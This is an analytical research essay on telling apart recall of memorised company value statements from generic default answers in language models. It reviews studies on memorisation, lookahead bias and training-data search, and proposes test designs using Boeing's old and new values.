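The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for the Gemini models to more than 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Texts that explain or inform had at least three times the rate of creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%. At least half of the stories and explanations that people had written for the same prompts contained no match. News articles about events before the training cutoff overlapped almost twice as much as articles about later events, so memory was part of the reason for the models' higher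 rates. Only about 2.5% of the models' answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

The researchers also told the models to write completely original text that nobody could find online. The average rate fell from around 16% to around 6% for the Llama models, and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. Models still occasionally copied strings of 600 to 700 characters.

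A request for a company's values is closer to an encyclopedia article than to a short story, so this study gives some reason to expect copying. However, the overlap rate would be a poor measure of copying in the list. "Integrity, respect, innovation" has 30 characters, and almost every text in the study contained a match of that length, including those written by people. McKesson's five values make a string of about 65 characters, which would count as a match if the model gave them in the published order, but probably not in another order. Many of the 50-character matches were also stock phrases that two people could easily write independently.

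More recent measurements suggest that ordinary prompts lead to little long copying. Barmina and colleagues used three models with fully public training data, so they could check every answer against the texts that the model had really seen. They counted answers that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data:

| Prompt | Answers with a long copy |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
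| Sentences close in subject and style to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The high figure at the bottom comes from a model that often produced coding exercises and other code when left to write freely. Most of the long passages copied without a prompt were duplicated boilerplate, such as licences and templates.

These were base models, and the further training that turns a base model into an assistant could raise or lower the rates. The researchers also left out prompts that mention a document's topic, title or author without quoting it. "What are McKesson's values?" closely resembles such a prompt. The rates for questions like this could be well above those for everyday sentences, because training links the company's name to the statement.

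### When ChatGPT did not repeat the statement

A 2024 study in SF Magazine, the online edition of the journal *Strategic Finance*, provides the clearest evidence that naming a famous company does not automatically make a model recall its mission statement. The researchers collected the published statements of the top 22 companies in the S&P 500 and asked ChatGPT to write new ones, with prompts such as "Create a new memorable mission statement for [company]". They then asked 200 American business professionals which version they preferred.

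ChatGPT's statements were repetitive across industries and used generic wording. Its answers for Disney and Boeing shared a 21-word sentence about sustainability and social responsibility, which included a promise to "make a positive impact on our communities and the planet". The next sentence in both answers began with a promise to use the company's resources and expertise, to "make a meaningful difference in the world" for Disney and to "create a better world for future generations" for Boeing. Either passage would suit both an entertainment company and an aircraft manufacturer. About 54% of respondents still favoured the ChatGPT versions.

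Disney and Boeing have published a great deal about themselves, and others have written far more about them, so ChatGPT's training data very probably included descriptions of both companies' aims. Yet the text ChatGPT wrote was not specific to either company. This is a direct example of a generic default, although in mission statements rather than value lists.

The word "new" in the prompts considerably weakens the study as evidence about recall. A model that follows instructions will avoid the published statement even if it has memorised it, and Aerni and colleagues found that asking for originality reduces copying. ChatGPT may have been able to recite all 22 existing statements. To find out, the researchers would have needed to ask for those as well, and the article describes no such check.

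But "new" doesn't explain why the two passages were so alike. A writer who knew both companies could have produced new statements about films for one and aircraft for the other. The request for something short and memorable may have encouraged slogans. A simpler possibility is that ChatGPT reused text from its Disney answer. The article describes the Boeing request as the next prompt after Disney, and if both were made in one conversation, ChatGPT's input included the Disney answer when it wrote about Boeing. The article does not say whether the researchers started a new conversation each time.

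The article also doesn't give the version of ChatGPT. Models have improved greatly since 2024, and a current one might write more distinctive statements for the same prompts. It might also recall more, if memorisation has continued to grow with model size. The study shows that a model can write generic text about a well-known company when asked for something new, but not how often a model would do so when asked what the company's values are.

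### Do models have one default?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports similar repetition in open-ended writing, where a single model tends to repeat itself across answers and different models give similar answers. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 responses to "Write a metaphor involving time", and the responses formed two main clusters.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this reading. Its reproduction used 15 models and 12 topics, with 750 responses per topic, and found more than two clusters every time. It also objects that the original study did not measure the similarity of people's answers to the same prompts.

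This objection matters for value lists because companies' published statements are already similar. If a model's lists for 50 companies overlap by 40% on average and the published statements overlap by only 15%, the model has a strong default. If the published statements also overlap by 40%, the model may only be reflecting them. The metaphor experiment also repeated one prompt, while a default in value lists is similarity between answers to prompts that name different companies, so a model could give varied answers about time and still list the same values for every company.

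*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put questions from large surveys of human values to language models and found that advanced models converge on a narrow, idealised set of values. A model that knows little about a company might plausibly default to the same values when listing the company's own, but the study did not test this, since its questions sought the models' own answers and were not about organisations.

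### A correct list of common values

Suppose a firm's published values are integrity, respect and innovation, and a model asked about the firm lists the same three. The model may have recalled the published list, or it may have defaulted to generic values that it gives for most companies.

We can work out how much the match should change our minds:

odds of recall after the match = odds before × P(list | recall) / P(list | default)

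P(list | recall) is the probability that the model would write this list if it remembered the firm's statement, and P(list | default) is the probability if it had no information about the firm. For simplicity, we leave out inference and invention. Suppose recall and default seemed equally likely beforehand, and the model would produce the list 95% of the time by recall and 60% of the time by default. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, so the list raises the probability of recall only from 50% to 61%. If the default always produced these three words, the match would be no evidence for recall.

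If the model would write "bravery, imagination and decency" by default once in 10,000 times, the ratio is 9,500 and recall is almost certain.

The base rates of published values cannot replace P(list | default), because a list can be fairly unusual among companies and still be the model's standard answer. At the rates in the MIT Sloan Management Review sample, no more than about 8% of companies would list all three values if they chose them independently, so the match has a rarity score of at least 3.7 bits. But if the model writes the same three words for 60% of companies, seeing them again is worth only 0.7 bits.

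Asking the question again would do little to show whether a model has memorised a firm's values, since a default list can be as stable as a memorised one. Finding the firm's statement in the training data would show only that the model could have memorised it. The retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to a direct test. It involves removing every version of the statement from the training data, training the model again and checking whether the list changes. This would be far too expensive for a large commercial model. Even if it were done, a model that had memorised the statement might give the same three words after retraining, because they were also its default answer.

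## Tests for recall of a published value statement

Retraining a commercial model is too expensive, so researchers need tests they can run on a finished one. Most of these tests adapt methods from finance and from research on training data. Boeing is a useful example because it replaced its values in April 2025 and dated copies of both versions exist.

### Asking with only the name

The simplest test gives the model only the organisation's name. A suitable prompt is "List the official published values of Boeing in the company's own words. If you do not recall them, answer 'unknown'."

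We score the model's answer against a dated copy of the published statement, checking the values, their order and their wording separately. Boeing's *Our Values* lists safety and quality, trust, people focus, ownership, and innovation. A model that gives all five in that order has probably recalled them. The answer "Safety, integrity, innovation, teamwork, excellence" shares two themes with Boeing's list but would suit any aircraft manufacturer. We also score the answer against competitors' statements to see how much of the match is specific to Boeing.

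A model that can recite Boeing's published value statement perfectly on request may still draw on other sources when a user asks what people at Boeing care about. To test this, we can ask that question in a new conversation and check whether the answer repeats the official list.

The test can mislead if we count a correct guess as recall. The model may invent a list instead of answering "unknown", and a name like "Northern Children's Hospital" gives enough clues to make that list plausible.

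### Lookahead propensity

Finance researchers face a similar problem when they ask a model to predict share prices from old news, because the outcome may be in the model's training data. This is called lookahead bias. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) tests for it by giving Llama-3.3-70B, a downloadable Meta model, only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date. The model had to answer "up" or "down" for the share price's movement that day, or "unknown" if it did not recall.

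A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one. The researchers read off the probabilities of the three permitted answers and defined lookahead propensity (LAP) as:

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

LAP is near 1 when the model almost certainly picks a direction and near 0 when it almost certainly answers "unknown". In July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. When Gao and colleagues gave the model only Kodak's name, ticker and that date, it assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

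The main sample had 91,357 news headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. The model put nearly all the probability on "unknown" in about 42% of cases, and LAP was at least 0.95 in about 23%. The model's training data ended in December 2023, and LAP never reached 0.0001 in 7,806 queries about 2024. High LAP was much rarer for a second kind of fact, whether a company's capital spending had risen or fallen in a given quarter. LAP exceeded 0.5 in only 2.1% of those cases from the training period.

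Gao and colleagues also tested whether these memories affected the model's forecasts from headlines. The model rated each headline as bad, neutral or good news for the share price. A rating one step higher was associated with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher where LAP was 0, and 0.30 points higher where LAP was 1. The ratings still predicted returns in 2024, but LAP no longer made a detectable difference.

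The 2024 regression is weak evidence on its own, because LAP hardly varied that year, so the regression had little chance of detecting an effect. The sudden fall in LAP at the cutoff is stronger evidence, although a model could also have learned to answer "unknown" about any date after its training.

A model can have a high LAP and still be wrong. In 2020, average LAP was about 0.88, so the model nearly always committed to a direction. But over the whole period, a rise of one standard deviation in P(up) − P(down) was associated with a return only 0.127 percentage points higher, about 3% of a standard deviation in returns. A model that remembered most of those days would have predicted returns far better, so many of its confident answers were probably guesses.

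A model may list a company's values confidently without recalling its published value statement. To test for recall, we can ask, "Does Boeing's published value statement contain the phrase 'crush bureaucracy'? Answer yes, no or unknown." We then ask the same question about invented phrases in the same style, such as "smash silos". A much higher probability of "yes" for the real phrase than for the invented ones suggests recall, while a high probability for all of them suggests that the model tends to answer "yes" regardless of the phrase.

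### Counting unusual phrases

To test for recall, we count the unusual phrases that the generated list shares with the published statement and ignore common values. "Crush bureaucracy", from Boeing's previous statement, is much harder to guess than "integrity", so a match is better evidence of recall. It is best to choose the phrases before looking at the model's answers, because almost any coincidence can seem striking afterwards.

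A phrase is better evidence of recall if it is rare among value statements, even if it is common elsewhere. "Give a damn", from Boeing's current list, is an everyday idiom, but few companies would publish it as a behaviour they expect. We should also ask the model about Boeing's competitors. If it writes "crush bureaucracy" for several of them, it may tend to use that phrase for companies in general.

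An exact match with such a phrase is strong evidence of recall, but the model may not have learned it from the statement itself. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing sets new values after ‘brutal’ employee feedback* mentions seven of the fifteen behaviours in the new list, including "give a damn!" and "do cool things". Boeing's *737 production leaders explain what ‘Give a damn’ means* (2026) describes employees' interviews with CNBC about "give a damn". A model trained on this coverage could recall the phrase without having been trained on the full statement. "Look out for each other" and "make customer priorities ours" do not appear in the newspaper report, so a list that includes them is stronger evidence that the model learned from the statement.

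The test does not count a paraphrase such as "take personal responsibility", even if the model has recalled the idea behind "give a damn".

### Dating the version

When an organisation has changed its values, a generated list may show which version the model learned. Boeing (2023) and Boeing's *2024 Sustainability & Social Impact Report* (2024) both print the company's old statement in full. According to FlightGlobal, the chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, announced the new values to employees on 17 April 2025, and Boeing (2026) shows that they are still in force.

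| | Until April 2025 | Since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Headings | How we operate; how we act | Safety and quality; trust; people focus; ownership; innovation |
| Distinctive phrases | "Crush bureaucracy", "import best leadership practices" | "Give a damn!", "do cool things" |

The two versions differ more in wording than in meaning. Both mention safety, quality, accountability, trust, respect, excellence and innovation, so a researcher who coded them to common categories might struggle to tell them apart. Coding is sensible for measuring specificity, but a researcher needs the original phrases to date a version. Even word order can help, as the 2024 report gives Boeing's mission as "protect, connect and explore", whereas the current values page has "connect, protect and explore".

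Next we need to know when each model's training data ends. Anthropic's help page lists August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 3 could therefore have recalled only the old version, and Claude Opus 4.8 could have recalled either. If Claude Opus 3 wrote "crush bureaucracy" with no access to outside text, that would be good evidence of recall. If it wrote "give a damn", that would suggest that it had received newer text or that the stated cutoff was wrong.

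Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a less clear case. Its training data runs to July 2025, but Anthropic describes the model's knowledge as most extensive and reliable only up to January 2025. Boeing revised its list between those dates, so the training data may contain only a few copies of the new list and many of the old one.

If a model trained after the revision still gives the old list, it is probably relying on memory. The old list includes "crush bureaucracy", which someone inferring Boeing's values from its industry would have no reason to suggest. It also includes "eliminate traveled work", but that is weaker evidence because it is factory jargon that could appear in other texts about Boeing. The answer does not show when the model learned the list, because old versions stay online. Boeing's profile on the recruitment site SEEK still shows a shortened copy of the old values. It omits "crush bureaucracy"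 and has "a global team" where the 2024 report has "a global, diverse team". A model trained on that page would learn an edited version of the old list.

A model whose training ended before a revision can't have recalled the new statement, but its list may still match part of that statement. Claude Opus 3 might list safety, trust and innovation for Boeing because those ideas were in the old statement or because they suit an aircraft manufacturer. This overlap is a baseline for later models. If a later model matches the new statement no better than Claude Opus 3 does, the match is poor evidence that it recalled the new statement.

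Older revisions can't provide this baseline for current models. UNLEASH's *Do Metamates have a good work-life balance?* lists "Be Bold" and "Build Social Value" among Facebook's 2007 values. The company, by then called Meta, announced a new set in February 2022. Fortune (2022) gives six principles, including "Live in the Future" and "Meta, Metamates, Me". Every Claude model on Anthropic's help page has training data from after that change. We could still test which version a model follows, but should use both company names because "Facebook" may prompt the older list. "Move Fast" appears in both sets, so it can't show which one an answer follows.

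### Comparing probabilities

A model may have learned a statement but still write a generic list, because the generic list is more probable. We can look for such hidden knowledge by measuring how much the organisation's name raises the probability of its published list:

Contrast = log p(list | name, sector) − log p(list | sector)

Each term is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to the successive tokens in the list. With base-2 logarithms, the contrast is in bits, and each bit means that the name doubles the probability of the list again.

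The name may also make other corporate lists more probable, for example by signalling a large American company. To allow for this, we repeat the calculation with decoys, which are invented lists of similar length and style that are about as probable as the published list when the model sees only the sector. The figures in this example are invented:

| List | With name and sector | With sector only | Contrast |
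|---|---|---|---|
| Published: safety and quality, trust, people focus, ownership, innovation | −24 | −33 | 9 |
| Decoy: safety and reliability, respect, customer care, commitment, curiosity | −31 | −34 | 3 |
| Decoy: quality and care, honesty, team focus, responsibility, creativity | −33 | −35 | 2 |
| Decoy: safety and service, loyalty, team spirit, dedication, progress | −31 | −32 | 1 |
| Generic: safety, integrity, innovation, teamwork, excellence | −19 | −20 | 1 |

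The decoys gain 2 bits on average and the published list gains 9. The name therefore raises the published list's probability relative to a typical decoy's by 7 bits, a factor of 128. The generic list is still 32 times as probable as the published one, so the model would usually write the generic list if asked for Boeing's values.

With three decoys, the published list would come first by chance one time in four, which is too often for a firm conclusion. Using 19 decoys reduces this to one in 20. An overly specific sector description can also hide the effect of including the company's name. "American manufacturer of large passenger aircraft" almost identifies Boeing, so the name would appear to add very little.

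A large contrast shows that the name carries information about the list, but the model may not be recalling the statement. A model trained on text about Boeing's safety problems might assign a high probability to safety and quality as company values. Using the same values in different orders as decoys reduces this ambiguity. Boeing's website lists trust before people focus, The Spokesman-Review reverses those two, and FlightGlobal puts trust first and safety and quality last. If the name raises the probability of one order much more than the others, general knowledge of the company is unlikely to be the explanation.

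Researchers can get all the necessary probabilities from models whose weights they can download, such as Llama-3.3-70B. Closed models are harder to test. Gao and colleagues report that the major commercial providers expose probabilities for the tokens a model generates, and describe an OpenAI setting that returns the chosen token and the top five alternatives. These probabilities are enough for a one-word answer, but the likelihood contrast also requires probabilities for tokens the model would rarely choose.

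A rougher method, which works with any model, is to ask for the list many times with the company's name and many times with only its sector, then count how often each value appears in each set. If "people focus" appears in 60% of the lists with the name and 3% of those without it, including the name makes it 20 times as common, a difference of about 4.3 bits.

### Searching the training data

If a developer publishes a model's training data, we can search it for the statement. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for searching the training data of the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. The data for one of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool uses a search engine called infini-gram, which sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it. Copies of the same phrase are then next to each other, so the program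 can find and count them without reading the whole collection.

OLMoTrace finds the longest parts of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps those that are long or contain uncommon words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It keeps one passage for every 20 tokens in the answer, rounded up, so a value list of 15 tokens gets only one. It also rejects matches that continue past a full stop or line break, so if the model writes each value on its own line, it can match the values only one at a time. For value lists, it makes more sense to search infini-gram directly for an unusual phrase and check whether the documents connect it to the organisation.

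A search that finds a matching document does not show that the model used it, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents their tool finds as causes of an answer.

An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret, because a small change in the text can prevent an exact match. In text extracted from Boeing's 2023 report, a line break splits "Start with engineering excellence" in two. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem in computer code. OLMoTrace worked well on passages of seven tokens, but it performed much worse than another method on passages of more than 15 tokens when the researchers had renamed parts of the code. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents shared. A recruiter who rewords a value statement could break up a match in the same way.

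For most commercial models, researchers can search only a collection of web text that substitutes for the training data. The collection used by Aerni and colleagues ends in March 2022, before Boeing published its new values, so finding no match there would not show whether the training data of a 2026 model included them.

### Looking a statement up

Many AI assistants can search the web before answering and add relevant pages to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If Boeing's values page is among them, the model can copy the statement from its input instead of recalling it from training. Researchers who want to test recall must therefore turn web search off.

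Whether the model looked up Boeing's published values or recalled them makes no difference to someone who wants to know which values people at Boeing hold, because both lists seem equally specific. Running the test with search on and off shows which it did. If the model gives a generic list without search and Boeing's five values with it, the specificity comes from the search.

Removing the search tool is safer than telling the model not to use it. Researchers should also start a new conversation, upload no documents and turn off any feature that carries information over from earlier chats. They can check whether newer text is still reaching the model by asking about a value statement that was revised after its training cutoff. If a model trained on data only up to August 2023 includes "give a damn" and "do cool things" in a list of Boeing's values, it has almost certainly received newer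 text.

### When the model does not give the statement

A model that answers "unknown" may still have learned the statement. The prompt may have made it too cautious, or it may decline to reproduce a company's text. A model may also paraphrase the values, or have learned them from news reports without learning the official wording. In all these cases, the name-only query can fail to detect recall even though the model's ordinary value list depends on it.

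Asking in several ways reduces this risk. We can reword the request, ask yes-or-no questions about individual phrases, or give the model the start of the statement to continue. The continuation should begin after any distinctive words in the prompt, or the model could repeat them. Changing the randomness of the output is unlikely to help much, since Aerni and colleagues found that this had a negligible effect on copying.

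If these attempts fail and the likelihood contrast is close to zero, recall becomes much less plausible, though the tests could still have missed it. Failure to find recall in one model is also little evidence about another.

### Membership-inference tests

A membership-inference test tries to establish whether a particular text was in a model's training data, usually by checking whether the model assigns the text an unusually high probability. The result can easily mislead when the text is a value statement. The retraining experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that a model can complete a passage even if its training data contained only near-duplicates of it. The test might wrongly classify such a passage as training data.

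To calibrate such a test, researchers need some texts that were in the training data and some that were not. For a closed model, they might compare texts published before and after the training cutoff, but these can differ in more than whether the model was trained on them. Boeing's new values sound more like ordinary speech than its old ones, which contain management jargon, so a model might assign the two sets different probabilities even if it had been trained on neither.

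The test also measures something slightly different. A model can recall Boeing's values from a news report without having been trained on the values page, and it can fail to recall them even if it was trained on the page. A positive result is therefore supporting evidence at best. The likelihood contrast is more useful because it measures the connection between the company's name and the list.

### Choosing a test

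| Test | Access needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Name-only query | Ordinary use of the model, without web search, and a dated copy of the statement | Mistaking a guess for recall, or a refusal for ignorance |
| Unusual phrases | The generated list and a sample of other organisations' statements | Missing paraphrases, or crediting the statement with a phrase learned from the news |
| Version dating | Dated copies of two versions and a reliable training cutoff | Relying on ideas that appear in both versions |
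| Likelihood contrast | Token probabilities for any list, usually from a downloadable model | Mistaking general knowledge of the company for recall |
| Training data search | The model's full training data | Missing reworded copies, or treating a match as the cause of the answer |
| Membership inference | Usually token probabilities, plus texts known to be inside and outside the training data | Mistaking near-duplicates or differences in style for membership |

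## Comparing well-known and obscure organisations

If models write specific value lists by recalling published statements, the lists should be less specific for organisations whose statements are rarer in the training data. If one bank's statement appears in thousands of training documents, a model should reproduce that bank's unusual values. If a similar bank's statement appears on only a single page, the same model should omit that bank's unusual values and produce its generic default list. A model that inferred values from sector, size and country would do about equally well for both banks.

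The closest available evidence concerns academic references, company revenues and basic facts such as the location of a company's headquarters, rather than value lists. A model is less likely to guess these correctly than to guess that a company lists integrity, so correct answers show more clearly what it has memorised.

### How recall depends on frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. A checking service compared the title, authors, year and other details of the 8,913 references the models returned with publication records, and another model judged whether each reference was relevant. Multiplying the two results gave a quality score between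 0 and 1.

The main analysis used 16 models of known size, from one billion to 405 billion parameters. Their scores followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters in the model, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variance in the scores, of which size alone explained 42%. Within single model families the figure was 74–94%, although two of the four families had only three sizes.

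The fitted values were 1.48 for α and 0.46 for β. If a model scores 0.50 on one topic, the curve predicts 0.61 on a topic with ten times as many works. A model ten times as large would score 0.81 on the original topic.

At the bottom of the curve, models filled in a template. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B used the surname Smith in all 24 topics. This resembles a generic default, since the model produces something of the right form from the most common elements.

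The correlation between score and topic frequency was also close to zero (0.02) for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size, which had the best average score. Yet it scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout. A comparison of value lists could therefore miss the effect of frequency in a very large model if the organisations chosen as obscure were only moderately obscure.

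Larger models also recalled less famous papers. The median citation count of correctly recalled papers was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. If recall of value statements follows the same pattern, the smallest models in a family should write generic lists for nearly all organisations, medium-sized models should write specific lists only for organisations with widely copied statements, and the largest should also write them for organisations with rarer statements. Testing several sizes would therefore be more informative than testing one.

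The study is correlational, and it uses the number of works on a topic as a stand-in for the topic's frequency in the training data, which the researchers could not see. Smith co-founded the checking service, so the other authors tested it separately. It agreed with human reviewers in 94.4% of ratings, and every disagreement was over a real paper it had failed to confirm. The larger uncertainty is whether the curve applies to value lists at all. A model that recalls nothing about a company will still get some common values right, so its score would not fall to zero as the score for references can.

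### Large and small companies

Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, tested what models know about individual companies. They asked 197,011 questions of the form "What was the revenue of this company in this financial year?", covering 17,621 companies listed in the United States between 1980 and 2022. They counted figures within 10% of the true revenue as correct and all other figures as hallucinations, and put answers without a figure in a third group.

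The researchers then used logistic regression to relate each outcome to the company's market value, allowing for differences between years. With each tenfold increase in market value, the odds of a correct figure rose by a factor of 2.5 (GPT-4o) to 3.6 (GPT-4o mini). We would expect this if models recall more about companies that appear more often in their training data.

The odds of a wrong figure also rose with market value, by a factor of 1.1 (GPT-4o) to 1.8 (Llama-3-8B). The models gave more correct figures and more fabricated ones for larger companies, and more often gave no figure for small companies. Shah and colleagues suggest that the models were more confident about large companies. GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 gave similar results on a smaller sample.

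The same thing could happen with value lists and be much harder to notice, because anyone can check a revenue figure against the accounts, but five invented values for a famous company may look plausible. If a model answers more readily about famous companies, its lists for them may seem more tailored even when nothing in them is recalled from the companies' published statements.

### Companies in different countries

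Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, wrote multiple-choice questions about the industry, founding year, headquarters and key people of 2,135 companies from 15 stock market indices. Without any supporting text, all six models answered more accurately about companies in large, English-dominant markets than about those in smaller or less represented ones. Company size also affected accuracy, but the differences between markets remained when the researchers controlled for revenue. A fair comparison of value lists therefore has to match organisations on both size and country.

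The researchers also gave the models the opening paragraph of the company's Wikipedia page, to see whether supplying the information would remove the differences. They left out questions about founding year, headquarters and key people if the paragraph did not contain the answer. The table compares the markets where each model had been least accurate with those where it had been most accurate:

| Fact and model | Weakest markets, without → with paragraph | Strongest markets, without → with paragraph |
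|---|---|---|
| Founding year, GPT-5 | 93% → 98% | 100% → 100% |
| Founding year, Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% → 21% | 76% → 85% |
| Key people, GPT-5 mini | 47% → 65% | 83% → 93% |
| Headquarters, Llama-70B | 38% → 40% | 94% → 93% |
| Industry, GPT-5 | 80% → 79% | 99% → 100% |

The paragraph nearly closed the gap for GPT-5 on founding years and helped GPT-5 mini with key people in both groups. It made almost no difference to answers about industry. These comparisons are rough, because the "without" figures are midpoints of ranges and the excluded questions, including 86% of those about key people, may have been easier or harder than the rest. Claude Sonnet 4's 21% is suspiciously low, since guessing among four options would give 25% and the paragraph contained the year. A fault in the format or scoring may be partly responsible.

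Supplying the wrong text did more damage. When the researchers inserted the company's name into another company's paragraph, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 86–95% of its previously correct answers about industry, and GPT-5 changed 53–67%. An assistant with web search could make a similar mistake with an obscure firm if it found the values page of a company with nearly the same name, and produce a list specific to the wrong organisation.

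Web search can't be relied on to remove the difference between well-known and obscure organisations. If a gap remains with search on, it may be due to recall, but the search may also have returned poor pages, or the model may have made poor use of good ones. The comparison should therefore also be run with search off.

### Fame is a poor measure of coverage

An organisation can be famous even if little is written about its values. A football club may be in the news every day while its value statement appears only in its annual report, whereas a small software firm may repeat its values in hundreds of job advertisements. If we sorted these organisations by fame, we would wrongly expect the model to recall the club's statement rather than the firm's.

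Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, separated the two kinds of frequency. For 14,837 questions drawn from Wikipedia, they counted how often any fact about the subject appeared in the text and how often the kind of fact asked for appeared. For "Where did George H. W. Bush study?", the first count covers all facts about Bush, and the second covers only those about his education. Accuracy rose consistently with both counts, but not with the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the measure of popularity in earlier research.

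Other measures of prominence also have weaknesses. *Same question, different history* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.20 between the size of a rival claimant's Wikipedia article and how often models named that person when asked who deserves credit for an invention. In the revenue study, a one-standard-deviation rise in the number of Robinhood users who held a company's shares raised the odds of a correct answer by 11–77%, depending on the model. The same rise in a Bloomberg measure of unusual interest among professional investors raised them by about 2% at most. Bloomberg's measure compares current interest with the past month, so a company that is always in the news may not score highly.

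For value lists, the most relevant measure is the number of documents that contain both the organisation's name and a distinctive phrase from its statement. Researchers can count these in an open training collection. For a commercial model with undisclosed training data, a count from an open collection is still a proxy, but a closer one than market value or page views.

Sorting organisations by fame and by this count gives four groups, and two explanations of specificity make different predictions for them:

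| Organisation | Published statement | If recall explains specificity | If general knowledge of the organisation explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | Widely copied | Specific list | Specific list |
| Well known | Rarely copied | Generic list | Specific list |
| Obscure | Widely copied | Specific list | Generic list |
| Obscure | Rarely copied | Generic list | Generic list |

The usual comparison, between famous companies with widely copied statements and obscure ones with rarely copied statements, can't distinguish the two explanations. The middle rows can, though real results would be less clear-cut. Maekawa and colleagues found that large models could recall some rarely stated facts about frequently mentioned subjects, so a large model might also recall the football club's statement.

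### A design with matched pairs

We can compare pairs of organisations that are as similar as possible except in how widely others have copied their statements. One pair might be two British logistics firms with about 5,000 employees each. Both list five values, including two that fewer than 2% of companies share, but one firm's statement appears in 3,000 documents and the other's in 12.

The published statements should have similar rarity scores, say within one bit of each other, based on sector base rates. Otherwise, a model's recall could look better for one firm simply because that firm publishes more unusual values. We should also match the organisations on fame where possible, or choose pairs from each fame row in the table above.

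The model then writes several lists for each organisation, with web search off, a fixed number of values and the same set of differently worded prompts. Coders who don't know the organisations' names sort the values into common categories. For each list, we calculate the overlap advantage, using other statements from the same sector as the comparison. We average this over the lists for each organisation and subtract:

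D = average advantage for the widely copied statement − average advantage for the rarely copied one

D should be above zero on average across the pairs if the model recalls published value statements, and close to zero if it uses only sector, size and country.

The number of pairs matters more than the number of lists, because repeated lists for one organisation are not independent evidence. If D varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.20, an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.08 at the 5% significance level requires about (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 / 0.08)², or 49 pairs. With five prompts for each organisation, generating the 490 lists is a modest amount of work for a model, but finding 49 good pairs would be much harder.

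### Other explanations for a gap

Famous firms may publish more distinctive statements. In a related result, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) reports that different models' marketing ideas varied much more for some brands than for others. The paper suggests this is because brands such as Nike and Patagonia appear more often in public text and have more distinctive positions in the market. Matching on rarity removes most of this problem from the paired design. As a check, a judge can try to match the published statements to their organisations with the names removed. If the judge does equally well with both groups, the statements are about equally distinctive.

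Matching on rarity limits the conclusions because it may select famous firms with unusually plain values or obscure firms with unusually striking ones. The result might not hold for more typical organisations.

Reporting about culture is harder to control for. Journalists and former employees write more about some organisations than others, so a model may know something about how people behave at an organisation without recalling its value statement. Comparing organisations with equal amounts of such reporting would help, but articles about a company's culture often quote its official values. Excluding the articles that quote them would still leave articles that paraphrase them. No comparison of different organisations can fully separate the effect of a widely copied statement from the effect of extensive reporting.

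A very unusual culture may both draw attention to a company and lead it to write an unusual value statement. A matched design can balance the measured features of the statements, but it can't provide an otherwise identical company that nobody wrote about.

Differences in how often a model answers can distort the result in either direction. Suppose a model gives a list for 95% of prompts about widely covered firms, with an average overlap advantage of 0.20. For less-covered firms, it gives a list for only 40% of prompts, with an average advantage of 0.18, and otherwise answers "unknown". The gap is 0.02 if we drop the prompts without a list, and 0.19 − 0.07 = 0.12 if we score them as zero.

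Excluding refusals when calculating recall favours obscure organisations, because the model probably answers about the ones it knows best. Scoring refusals as zero lowers recall whether the model doesn't know the values or is just being cautious. We can run one set of prompts that allows "unknown" and another that requires a list, and report the refusal rate separately. Requiring a list removes the difference in willingness to answer, but it encourages the model to invent values.

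A model can invent values for an obscure organisation that look like knowledge of it. For example, a model that knows nothing about "Harbour Light Credit Union" might use clues in the name to list guidance, safety and community every time. These lists would pass the repeat check because they would agree with one another and differ from those for other credit unions. Scoring them against the published statement removes most of the credit for invented values. Lists for made-up organisations with similar names can show how many values match by luck.

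A model may also respond to the idea of a famous or obscure company. *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (2024) found that models linked negative attributes to local brands more often than to global ones. The bias remained when the researchers replaced the brand names with the phrases "global brand" and "local brand", so it did not depend on recalling anything about a particular brand. A different bias may affect foreign companies. According to *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026), Cao and colleagues found that models trained in the United States made more optimistic forecasts for Chinese firms, and attributed this to differences in the training data.

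Because of such stereotypes, a model might list "innovation" for every famous company and "community" for every local one. To measure this, we can ask the model for the values of "a well-known British logistics company" and "a little-known British logistics company" without naming either. Any difference between the lists comes from the description. It also helps to use other firms of similar fame when calculating the overlap advantage, so that a value the model lists for all famous companies doesn't count as specific to one.

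### Comparing an organisation with itself

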